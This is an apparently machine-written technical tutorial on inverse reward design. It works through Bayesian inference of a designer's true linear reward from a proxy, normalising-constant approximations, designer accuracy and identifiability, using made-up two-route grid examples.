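# Recovering a true reward from a proxy when hypotheses are restricted to linear rewards

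## A written reward as evidence about the intended one

Inverse reward design is a method for inferring what the designer of an AI agent wants from the reward function that the designer wrote. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent acts to maximise the total. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell the two apart and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Because the perception system was not trained on lava, its output there is meaningless and the resulting reward is arbitrary, so the robot may well drive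 into the lava.

Alice's reward produced good driving in every place she had in mind but failed in one she hadn't considered. The reward she wrote down is called the proxy reward. The true reward expresses what she wants, and she knows it only implicitly, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, notes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the proxy as an observation about the true reward and interpret it in light of the places for which Alice wrote it. Those places had no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same driving there. A robot that knows where Alice tested her reward should therefore leave open the possibility that she intended one that penalises lava.

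In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour was right. Two decades later, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same loop of writing a proxy, training an agent, watching what it does and editing the reward.

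### Environments, features and hypotheses

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following it. An environment and a reward function together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of problems like Alice's. The training environment is the one she had in mind when she wrote the proxy, and a test environment is a new one in which the robot then acts.

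The reward function does not see a state as Alice sees it. It sees features, the numbers by which someone has chosen to describe the state. For a car, Abbeel and Ng suggest features such as whether it has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. Summing the features along a trajectory gives its feature counts, and the same name serves for the expected sum under a policy. A linear reward multiplies each feature count by a weight and adds up the results:

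r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) its feature counts and w the list of weights.

In a made-up example, the features count steps on dirt, steps on grass, steps on lava, and whether the robot reaches the target. The true weights are −1, −2, −50 and +10. Alice's proxy has the same weights except for lava, which she leaves at 0. Her training map has a dirt route of six steps and a grass shortcut of four. Under both the true reward and the proxy, the dirt route earns 10 − 6 = 4 and the grass shortcut earns 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot takes the dirt route and Alice is satisfied. A new map has the same dirt route and a shortcut with one step of dirt and three of lava. The robot takes this shortcut because it earns 9 under the proxy, although it earns −141 under the true reward.

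The robot does not know the true weights. Its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it treats as possible, consists of linear rewards on the four features. The prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before taking the proxy into account, and the posterior is the probability it gives each one afterwards.

### Reward design and its inverse

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked what makes a reward function good to give an agent. They start from a distribution of environments and a separate fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward is the one that leads an agent learning from it to the highest expected fitness.

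The best reward function for an agent need not look much like the fitness function used to judge it. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on a simulated agent in a six-by-six grid. The agent gained fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way.

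Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt this set-up, from a 2010 version of the work, as the reward design problem. It consists of a true reward, an environment, a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent is given a particular proxy. The designer has to pick a proxy that leads the agent to earn a high true reward. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, uses a similar set-up but replaces the true reward with a score for how well the trained policy follows an instruction.

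In Singh and colleagues' hunger experiment, the learner is limited and a cleverly chosen reward makes up for it. The 2017 paper instead treats the designer, Alice, as limited, because she overlooks things. In inverse reward design, the robot therefore works back from the proxy Alice picked to the true reward. It is also given the training environment, the set of available proxies and the agent model, and it infers a posterior over the hypothesis space rather than a single reward.

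The inference assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the more true reward it leads to in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a likelihood that rises exponentially with the true reward earned, at a rate that depends on beta, the designer's accuracy. A high beta means the designer reliably picks proxies that work. If beta is zero, the choice of proxy gives no information about the true reward.

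The assumption is about behaviour, so the proxy need not resemble the true reward. A thirst penalty like the one above would be a likely choice if the agent model reproduces the learner's limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also want the robot to treat two hypotheses as equally likely if they would have produced similar behaviour in training, even when one of them is the reward that Alice wrote, so the robot would not favour her zero for lava just because she wrote it.

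They compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's choice of proxy is evidence in the same way, because if she had not minded grass, she could have written a proxy that sent the robot across it. Her map had no lava, so no proxy available to her would have made the robot drive better or worse around lava there, and her choice gives no evidence about how she feels about lava.

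The assumption also requires the robot to know which environment Alice had in mind and to have a reasonably accurate model of how she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their error model is simple, and they leave designers' systematic biases to future work.

### How the evidence differs from a demonstration

The most closely related problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In that setting, Alice would drive, and the robot would infer which rewards make her driving a good choice.

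*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts the two methods into one scheme. In both, a person chooses from a set of options, and the robot assumes that the choice is roughly the best one by the true reward. A demonstrator chooses among trajectories, which the true reward can score directly. A designer chooses among proxy rewards, and the true reward can score a proxy only after someone works out how the agent would behave under it. This extra step takes computation because each proxy considered requires solving a separate planning problem, but the designer need not be able to perform the task herself.

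Many rewards usually explain the same demonstrations, so researchers add further assumptions to choose among them. In reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for the machine-learning conference NIPS, one referee asked whether a reward written by the designer, which gives a number for every possible drive, could make such assumptions unnecessary. Under the central assumption it cannot do so in general, because the proxy counts only through the behaviour it produces in the training environment, and many rewards can explain that behaviour too. The robot still learns more than it would from watching a single drive, because it has the whole policy, including what that policy would do on parts of the training map that a demonstrator happened not to visit.

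### Why linear rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt linear rewards without giving a reason. One reason found in other work is that linear rewards can reduce the number of unknowns. Abbeel and Ng ran experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where a separate reward for every cell would require 16,384 numbers. They described each cell by which of 64 blocks it lay in, so they had only 64 weights to learn.

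Restricting hypotheses to linear rewards also reduces computation. A policy's expected total reward is the dot product of the reward's weights and the policy's expected feature counts, so once those counts are known, evaluating the policy under another hypothesis takes a few multiplications and no new simulation. This saves a lot of computation when a method compares many hypotheses, although finding the best policy for each one still requires planning.

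A person can also read the weights of a linear reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train agents against the worst true reward compatible with a proxy, and add a linear version partly so that a person can see which features that worst case exploits. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also choose linear rewards, for computational feasibility and interpretability. They credit Ng and Russell with the argument that any non-linearity can go into the features.

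*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes that last argument explicitly: a linear reward loses no expressiveness, because the features may be any non-linear function of the state. This is correct, but it assumes that somebody has found the right features. In a finite environment, giving each state its own feature makes every possible reward linear. But there are then as many weights as states, and a proxy tested in some states provides no information about the rest unless the prior links them.

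Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call linear rewards a "key limitation". They write that their method cannot perform well unless the prior gives weight to the true reward or to a reasonable approximation of it, and that the hypothesis space would probably contain no such reward if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue colour values. A NIPS referee had asked what to do about the prior, while granting that there would be no universal answer. Their condition states what a prior must include but gives designers no way to test whether a particular prior includes it.

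### Four meanings of "recovered"

The stated goal of inverse reward design is to recover the true reward. That can mean at least four things:

1. The inferred weights are exactly the true weights.
2. They are the true weights up to a positive scale factor and a constant added to the reward of every state.
3. They lead to the same best behaviour as the true weights in the training environment.
4. They lead to the same best behaviour as the true weights in new environments.

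Alice's two maps distinguish them. Each row below lists the weights that an inference might return for dirt, grass, lava and target, in that order.

| Inferred weights | Exact | Up to scale and constant | Same best route in training | Same best route on the lava map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −50, 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| −2, −4, −100, 20 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| −1, −2, −3, 10 | no | no | yes | yes |
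| −1, −2, 0, 10 (the proxy) | no | no | yes | no |

The true reward does not need to be recovered exactly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant to every state leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment on the same states. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the same best policies as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh's environments never end, and those of the 2017 paper run for a fixed number of steps. If a trip instead ends when the robot arrives, adding a constant can change the best policy, because longer routes collect the constant more times. Subtracting 2 per step on Alice's training map lowers the dirt route's total to −8 but the grass shortcut's only to −6, so the robot takes the shortcut.

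Matching the true reward's best behaviour in training is much weaker than recovering the reward itself, but it is often enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity in a reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on this. It produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though they state that it may never find that reward. Two rewards should count as having the same best behaviour only if they share the full set of optimal policies. Sharing one optimal policy is too weak a test, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and would pass.

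Whether a recovered reward succeeds in new environments depends on the environments. A lava weight of −3 is far from −50, but it still keeps the robot on the dirt in the map above. If the robot instead has to choose between one step of lava and a dirt detour of twenty steps, it crosses the lava with a weight of −3 and takes the detour with a weight of −50. Success in all possible environments is as strict a requirement as recovering the reward up to scale and a constant, because Amin and Singh also prove the converse of their result, that two rewards with the same best policies in every environment can differ only by scale and a constant.

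The central assumption of inverse reward design relates the proxy to behaviour in training, but Alice needs good behaviour elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues warn that no guarantee is possible when the two environments have very different reachable states, because the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases, which in a Bayesian method are the prior. Liu and colleagues find the same gap when they require the true reward to correlate with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the true reward is unconstrained and could be arbitrarily bad. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot mostly avoided the lava without having learned its weight, because it planned for the worst of the rewards that were still plausible under its posterior.

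## Inferring reward weights from a proxy, step by step

To compute a posterior over Alice's true weights, the robot starts from the training environment, a prior over candidate weights and a list of the proxies she could have written. The computation has five steps:

1. Take the list of possible proxies, including the one Alice wrote.
2. Plan with each proxy in the training environment to find out how the robot would behave under it.
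3. Record the feature counts of each of these behaviours.
4. For each candidate set of true weights, compute the true reward that each behaviour would earn. Turn these rewards into the probability that Alice would pick the proxy she wrote and not another one.
5. Multiply that probability by the candidate's prior probability, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

All the planning happens in step 2, before any candidate comes into play.

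### The likelihood and the posterior

Write w̃ for the weights of Alice's proxy, w for a candidate set of true weights and M for the training environment. The probability in step 4 is the likelihood:

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Here μ(w̃) stands for the expected feature counts of a robot that plans with w̃ in M. The product w · μ(w̃) is therefore the true reward this robot would earn if w were the true weights. β is the designer's accuracy. Z(w) is the normalising constant, which adds up the same exponential for every proxy v on the list:

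Z(w) = Σ_v exp(β w · μ(v))

Dividing by Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum, because their proxy weights can take any value. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M) = P(w̃ | w, M) P(w) / Σ_w′ P(w̃ | w′, M) P(w′)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, and the sum runs over all candidates w′.

The feature counts μ depend on the agent model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a robot that picks each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward under the proxy, so better trajectories are more likely but never certain. (Their printed formula has w where it needs w̃, since the robot plans with the proxy.) *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) use a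 simpler model in which the robot always takes the best trajectory under the proxy.

### An example with two routes

These numbers are made up for illustration. A training map has two routes to the target. Route A crosses four dirt cells, and route B crosses one dirt cell and two grass cells. Both reach the target, so the target's weight makes no difference and the example leaves it out. The robot knows that a dirt cell is worth −1. It thinks grass is worth −1 or −3 and lava is worth 0 or −10, and it gives each of the four combinations a prior probability of 0.25. Alice can choose a proxy that sends the robot along route A or one that sends it along route B, and she chooses the first. Beta is 1.

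If grass is worth −1, route A earns −4 and route B earns −3, so Alice has picked the worse proxy. The likelihood of that choice is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻³) = 0.269. If grass is worth −3, route A still earns −4 but route B earns −7, so she has picked the better proxy, with a likelihood of e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷) = 0.953.

| Grass | Lava | Reward of A | Reward of B | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
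| −1 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 0.269 | 0.11 |
| −1 | −10 | −4 | −3 | 0.269 | 0.11 |
| −3 | 0 | −4 | −7 | 0.953 | 0.39 |
| −3 | −10 | −4 | −7 | 0.953 | 0.39 |

The two rows with grass at −3 add up to 0.78, up from 0.50. The two rows with lava at −10 still add up to 0.50, because neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero.

The list of proxies in step 1 is an assumption about what Alice could have written, and changing it changes the posterior even if her proxy, the map and the prior stay the same. Suppose Alice had four proxies to choose from, three of which lead to A. Someone picking at random would end up on A three times out of four, so her choice is weaker evidence against grass, and the probability of −3 rises only to 0.65. If three of the four lead to B instead, the probability rises to 0.89.

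The result also depends on how the robot is assumed to choose its route. Suppose both proxies give dirt −1, but the first gives grass −3 and the second gives it −1. A robot that picks its route at random in the way Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume takes route A 95% of the time under the first proxy and 27% of the time under the second. The two proxies now lead to more similar behavior, so the probability that grass has weight −3 ends at 0.73 instead of 0.78.

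### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Z(w) has one term for every proxy that Alice could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Even if each of 20 weights can take only ten values, there are 10²⁰ proxies. If the weights can take any value, no finite list can include every proxy.

Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable because it contains two sums that may be too large to compute. One is the sum over candidates in Bayes' rule. Computing it requires no further planning, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out, and the robot can also avoid it. Ratner and colleagues use the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes random moves between candidates and accepts or rejects each one based on the ratio of the two candidates' posterior probabilities. The sum over candidates cancels in this ratio because it is the same for both, but the other sum,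 Z(w), remains because it differs between candidates.

Without Z(w), the robot in the two-route example would learn nothing, because all the evidence comes from what the other route would have earned. Route A has no grass, so it earns −4 whether grass is worth −1 or −3, and both values would keep a probability of 0.50.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show that ignoring the normalising constant can also lead a robot to the wrong conclusion. In their example, the robot learns from demonstrations whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically, and the sum in the constant runs over trajectories. The horizontal reward never exceeds −5, and the vertical reward never falls below about −1.57. Without the constant, the vertical reward therefore gives every demonstration a higher score, even a perfect demonstration of holding the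 cup horizontally. As beta grows, the robot concludes that the person wants the cup vertical, whatever the demonstration. Hoegerman and Losey also show that, for linear rewards with weights of length 1, ignoring the constant is safe only if the feature counts of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, which they note is hard to arrange in practice.

The constant also keeps a candidate from becoming more probable just by assigning high reward to all behaviour. Suppose both routes on Alice's map began with the same five dirt cells. Every exponential in the numerator and in Z(w) would shrink by the same factor, e⁻⁵, so the posterior would stay the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any fixed amount added to the feature counts of every trajectory.

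When the list of proxies is finite and fairly short, the robot can compute Z(w) exactly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* does this by having the designer choose from small sets of proxies. Its experiments with these sets took each one from a pool of 100 proxies, ran the planner once for each proxy in the pool, and used the stored trajectories to score a million candidate rewards.

### Approximating the constant by sampling proxies

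The first approximation in the 2017 paper replaces the full list of proxies with a random sample of N. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add one more term, for the behaviour that the candidate w itself would produce if it were the proxy:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · μ(w)) + Σ_i exp(β w · μ(w_i))

The sum runs over the sampled proxies w_i.

The first term differs between copies of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. One preprint copy omits the exponential, giving w · μ(w) in the notation used here. The conference proceedings version includes the exponential but omits beta, and a web version includes both.

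The version with both beta and the exponential is the consistent one, since every term in the sum is the same kind of quantity. Leaving out the exponential can make the likelihood negative. In the two-route example, the candidate with grass at −1 would contribute −3 to the constant and a sampled proxy that leads to A would contribute 0.018, so the constant would be negative, and so would the likelihood. Leaving out beta makes no difference when beta is 1, but at a beta of 2 the same candidate's term would be 0.050 instead of 0.0025, about twenty times too large. Ratner and colleagues sample the constant in the same way, without the extra term, and include beta and the exponential in every term. The omissions therefore look like misprints.

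Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that the extra term helped empirically, but the two-route example suggests why. Suppose the robot samples a single proxy, and it leads to B. Without the extra term, the likelihood for grass at −3 is e⁻⁴ / e⁻⁷, or about 20, which can't be a probability, and the posterior for −3 jumps to 0.98. If the sampled proxy leads to A instead, both likelihoods equal 1 and the posterior stays at 0.50. With the extra term, the posterior is 0.84 if the sample leads to B and 0.65 if it leads to A, much closer to the exact 0.78. If the robot plans well, the extra term guarantees that each candidate's constant includes the best behaviour under that candidate, even when the sample misses it.

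The sampled proxies need planning only once, but the extra term needs a new plan for every candidate the Metropolis algorithm tries. He and Dragan found that this slowed inference considerably. They keep the extra term but compute it with the feature counts of the designer's proxy, μ(w̃), which they already have. This keeps the likelihood below 1, but it doesn't make up for a better route missing from the sample. When the only sampled proxy leads to A, both likelihoods become 0.5 and the robot again learns nothing about grass.

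In He and Dragan's driving simulation, choosing the next environment to show a designer requires solving 32,000 planning problems, because their method scores 500 candidate weights in each of 64 environments. Solving them one at a time, at about 2.6 a second, would take three and a half hours. Their planner instead solves 500 at once, which raises the rate to about 158 a second and shortens the whole step to four minutes. They note that this speed-up isn't feasible for planning problems in general, because it needs dynamics and rewards that the planner can differentiate.

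If the designer is reliable, replacing the constant with its largest term takes less computation, though it still requires one plan per candidate. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the resulting error disappears as beta grows, provided that each candidate has a single best trajectory. On Alice's two routes, the approximation gives a posterior of 0.73 for grass at −3 when beta is 1. When beta is 5, it gives 0.993, which matches the exact calculation to three decimals.

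### Approximating the proxy as imagined demonstrations

The second approximation in the 2017 paper gets rid of the other proxies altogether. The robot plans with Alice's proxy, records the feature counts, and then pretends that she has demonstrated behaviour with those feature counts beta times. From there it runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator picks each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its true reward. The constant becomes

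Z(w) = (Σ_ξ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

where the sum runs over the trajectories ξ that are possible in the training environment. (With continuous trajectories it is again an integral.) In a small grid, the robot can compute this sum for a candidate by working backwards from the last time step, without planning for any other proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the shortcut fits the spirit of the method, since the proxy only indicates which behaviour is good in the training environment. On the two-route map with a beta of 1, the shortcut gives the exact answer because each proxy corresponds to exactly one route. On larger maps, the exact constant compares Alice's choice with what other proxies would have led to, whereas the approximation compares it with every possible trajectory, including pointless detours that no proxy on the list would produce.

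The two calculations also differ when the designer is reliable. Suppose we add a candidate that puts grass at −6 and set beta to 10. Under both −3 and −6, a designer this reliable would almost certainly choose the proxy that leads to A, so the exact likelihoods are both practically 1 and the proxy provides almost no evidence for one value over the other. With imagined demonstrations, the likelihoods are 0.62 for −3 and 0.999 for −6. Each imagined demonstration comes from someone who would occasionally take route B if grass were worth only −3, so ten trips in a row along A suggest a stronger dislike of grass. But Alice made only one choice, and the apparent evidence about how much she dislikes grass comes from the approximation.

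### What designer accuracy does to the result

If one proxy leads to one more unit of true reward than another, Alice is e^β times as likely to choose it, or about 2.7 times when β is 1. The table applies this to the two-route example. Its last column uses imagined demonstrations.

| Beta | Likelihood if grass is −1 | Likelihood if grass is −3 | Posterior for −3 | Posterior for −3, approximated |
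|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.574 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.818 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Lava at −10 has a probability of 0.50 in every row.

Even as beta goes to infinity and the designer becomes perfectly rational, the robot learns only that route A is at least as good as route B, which means that grass is worth −1.5 or less. All values below −1.5 fit the choice equally well. More generally, *Active Inverse Reward Design* notes that a perfectly rational designer reveals only which proxy on the list is best, so the number of possible outcomes is at most the number of proxies. If she instead compares proxies two at a time, the robot can learn their complete order. A list of five then has up to 120 possible outcomes instead of five.

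Beta's meaning also depends on the size of the weights, because it appears in the likelihood only multiplied by w. Doubling every candidate weight therefore has the same effect as doubling beta. A beta of 1 may describe a careful designer when rewards are in the hundreds, but a careless one when they are all below 0.1.

Researchers usually set beta by hand, and the value they give the robot may differ from the designer's. He and Dragan simulate designers with a beta of 0.1 divided by the number of training environments, while their inference assumes a beta of 1. They chose the low value to keep the simulated designer noisy, because they found that proxies written for several environments quickly approach the true reward.

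A mismatch of this size could matter a lot on Alice's map. If grass is really worth −3 and her beta is 0.1, she has a 43% chance of choosing the proxy that leads to B. If she does, a robot that assumes a beta of 1 lowers the probability of −3 from 0.50 to 0.06, whereas a robot with the correct beta lowers it only to 0.45. Setting beta too high makes the robot confident in a mistake, while too low a value would have slowed its learning.

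### Independent errors

The likelihood also assumes that Alice's mistakes aren't habitual. It makes two proxies equally likely whenever they lead to equally good behaviour, but a real designer may leave the weight at zero for anything she hasn't thought about, or always make penalties too small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as one of independent and identically distributed errors, meaning that each mistake is drawn separately from the same distribution, with no bias that carries over from one choice to the next.

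The assumption has more influence when a designer writes several proxies. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, and they assume that, given the true reward, each proxy is independent of the others. The posterior is then the prior multiplied by the likelihoods of all the proxies:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N)

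If Alice faces the two-route choice on a second map and again picks the proxy that leads to A, the probability that grass has weight −3 rises from 0.78 to 0.93. After ten such maps, the odds in favour of −3 are about 310,000 to 1. This confidence is reasonable if she made ten separate judgements. But if she chose A every time because of one misunderstanding (say, she thought the green cells on the display were water), the ten proxies together provide no more evidence than the first, and the robot's near-certainty is unjustified.

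Ratner and colleagues tested their method on people, whose errors were not guaranteed to be independent. Across grid worlds and a planning task for a robot arm, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average than writing one proxy for all the environments. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. But the grid-world study, which had 30 participants, was a mild test of the independence assumption. Participants were shown the best trajectory and asked to write a reward that would produce it, so that there was a true reward to measure against. They could tune their weights badly, but they had little opportunity to misjudge which behaviour was good, which is the error most likely to recur across environments. When it does recur, the robot's model of the designer is wrong in a way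 that more proxies can't correct.

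## Which parts of a linear reward a proxy can determine

Suppose that the robot's model of Alice is correct and that her true reward is a weighted sum of its features. One proxy still leaves much of that reward undetermined, and rearranging the likelihood shows which parts. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β w · μ(w̃)) gives

P(w̃ | w, M) = 1 / Σ_v exp(β w · [μ(v) − μ(w̃)])

The bracketed term is the difference between the feature counts that result from another proxy v and those that result from Alice's proxy. The candidate weights w appear only in products with these differences.

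On the two-route map, counting dirt, grass, lava and target in that order, route A has feature counts (4, 0, 0, 1) and route B has (1, 2, 0, 1). Subtracting A from B gives (−3, 2, 0, 0), so the likelihood depends on the four weights only through twice the grass weight minus three times the dirt weight. The earlier example fixed the dirt weight at −1, so the likelihood depended only on the grass weight. If the dirt weight is unknown too, then dirt at +1 with grass at 0 has the same likelihood as dirt at −1 with grass at −3, because both give −3, even though a robot that put +1 on dirt would keep walking on dirt paths for as long as it could.

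### Directions without evidence

Raising the weight on dirt by 2 and the weight on grass by 3 leaves that number unchanged. This change is a direction in the space of weights, and it is orthogonal to a difference if their dot product is zero. Moving the weights along a direction orthogonal to every difference does not change the likelihood. The two-route map has three independent directions of this kind: lava alone, the target alone, and dirt and grass together in the ratio 2 to 3.

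A list of proxies that leads to k different behaviours has at most k − 1 independent differences, so it can provide evidence in at most k − 1 directions. Suppose Alice could also have written a proxy that sends the robot along route C, a detour over eight dirt cells. The new difference is (4, 0, 0, 0), which separates dirt from grass. With beta at 1, the likelihood is now 0.936 for dirt at −1 and grass at −3, but only 0.018 for dirt at +1 and grass at 0. The list still provides no evidence about the target weight because all three routes reach the target. To learn about that weight, the robot would need a list that includes a proxy under which it stays away from the target.

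The probabilities for a weight can change without direct evidence about it if the prior ties it to another weight. In the two-route example, the probabilities for the lava weight stayed at 50:50 because the prior treated lava and grass as independent. If the prior instead gave an 80% chance that lava is worth −10 when grass is worth −3, and a 20% chance when grass is worth −1, the same choice by Alice would raise the probability of −10 from 0.50 to 0.67, entirely because of the assumed link. A part of the reward counts as identified only if the evidence determines it under every reasonable prior, so the lava weight is not identified.

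### Absent, constant and duplicated features

No route on a lava-free map crosses lava, so the difference in features between any two routes is zero in the lava position. Adding more lava-free maps therefore does not help determine the lava weight. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the same point about demonstrations in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, where the reward of a state cannot be inferred if the demonstrator cannot reach it.

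Even when a feature is present, the training map provides no evidence about its weight if its count is the same on every route, as the target's is. In the grid world in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, each cell is dirt, grass, target or lava, so with a fixed number of steps the four counts always add up to the same total. Raising all four weights by the same amount therefore adds the same constant to every route's reward, which is harmless, as discussed earlier. On a lava-free training map, raising only the dirt, grass and target weights by the same amount doesn't affect how routes compare either. This second change matters because it makes lava worse relative to everything else. The training map can thus provide evidence in at most two of the four directions in weight space.

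Duplicated features cause a different ambiguity. In another version of the experiment, the robot has two sensors, and each of them reports whether a cell is grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agree in training. Write φ for their common reading and w₁ and w₂ for the weights on each sensor's features. The reward is then

w₁ · φ + w₂ · φ = (w₁ + w₂) · φ

so the evidence can bear only on the sum. In the test environment, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The table shows how much the split matters, using made-up weights that add up to −2 for grass and +10 for the target.

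| Grass, sensor 1 | Grass, sensor 2 | Target, sensor 1 | Target, sensor 2 | Reward of a lava cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three rows lead to the same behaviour in training and have the same likelihood. Splits with larger weights of opposite sign, such as 20 and −22 for grass, fit equally well, so the evidence is consistent with any value for the lava cell. How the posterior divides the sum depends only on the prior. If the sensors had disagreed on even one training cell that some routes cross and others avoid, there would have been some evidence about the split.

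### The size of the weights

Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling beta, so the robot can learn the size of the weights only if it already knows Alice's accuracy. Not knowing their size would be harmless if it affected all the weights equally, but Alice's proxy gives evidence only about dirt and grass, not lava. Suppose the prior puts lava at −10. If dirt is worth −1, the robot should accept a detour of up to nine dirt cells to avoid one cell of lava. If the weights on dirt and grass are both doubled, it should accept only four. A robot that is wrong about Alice's accuracy could therefore learn the correct ratio between the dirt and grass weights and still misjudge when to avoid lava.

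The shortcut that replaces the proxy with imagined demonstrations appears to determine the size of the weights. Its likelihood, after the same division, is proportional to

(1 / Σ_ξ exp(w · [φ(ξ) − μ(w̃)]))^β

Here beta is an exponent that counts the imagined demonstrations, and it no longer multiplies the weights. If the robot always takes route A under Alice's proxy, two demonstrations give a likelihood of 0.907 for weights of −1 on dirt and −3 on grass. One demonstration with both weights doubled gives 0.998. In the exact calculation, the two cases would be identical.

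The shortcut, however, finds the size of the weights that Alice wrote. As calculated earlier, under a proxy with dirt at −1 and grass at −3, a robot that chooses its route with some randomness takes route A 95% of the time. The shortcut looks for weights under which a demonstrator would take route A equally often, and the proxy's own weights fit perfectly. The same holds on any map, because this kind of inverse reinforcement learning gives the highest likelihood to weights that reproduce the recorded feature counts, and the proxy's weights reproduce the counts recorded under the proxy. As beta grows, the approximate posterior concentrates around the proxy's weights in every direction that has evidence. It would look like a precise estimate of the true reward, although the exact likelihood does not support that precision.

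### The cone of compatible weights

In the exact calculation, a perfectly accurate designer gives the robot the most evidence that one choice can provide. As beta goes to infinity, the likelihood of a candidate falls to zero if any other proxy would have earned more true reward under it. The candidates that remain satisfy

w · [μ(v) − μ(w̃)] ≤ 0 for every proxy v

With routes A, B and C, this means that dirt is worth at most zero and grass at most 1.5 times as much as dirt. Multiplying the weights by a positive number preserves these inequalities, so the remaining candidates form a cone with its tip at zero. The likelihood is the same everywhere inside the cone.

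Amin and Singh describe the corresponding result for demonstrations. The rewards that make an observed policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, however many environments the observer adds. Inverse reward design doesn't rule out the zero reward either, but it does make it less likely. If all the weights were zero, every proxy would be equally good and Alice would have no reason to prefer hers, so the likelihood on the three-route map is 1/3, compared with 1 inside the cone.

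Of the four meanings of recovery, the cone provides the third, the same best behaviour in training. This requires that the list include a proxy for every behaviour that could be best, and that the weights lie strictly inside the cone, since on its edge another route ties with the observed one. The cone doesn't determine the weights exactly, or even up to scale and a constant. With dirt at −1 and the target at 10, grass could be worth −1.6 or −1,000, and no rescaling turns one set of weights into the other.

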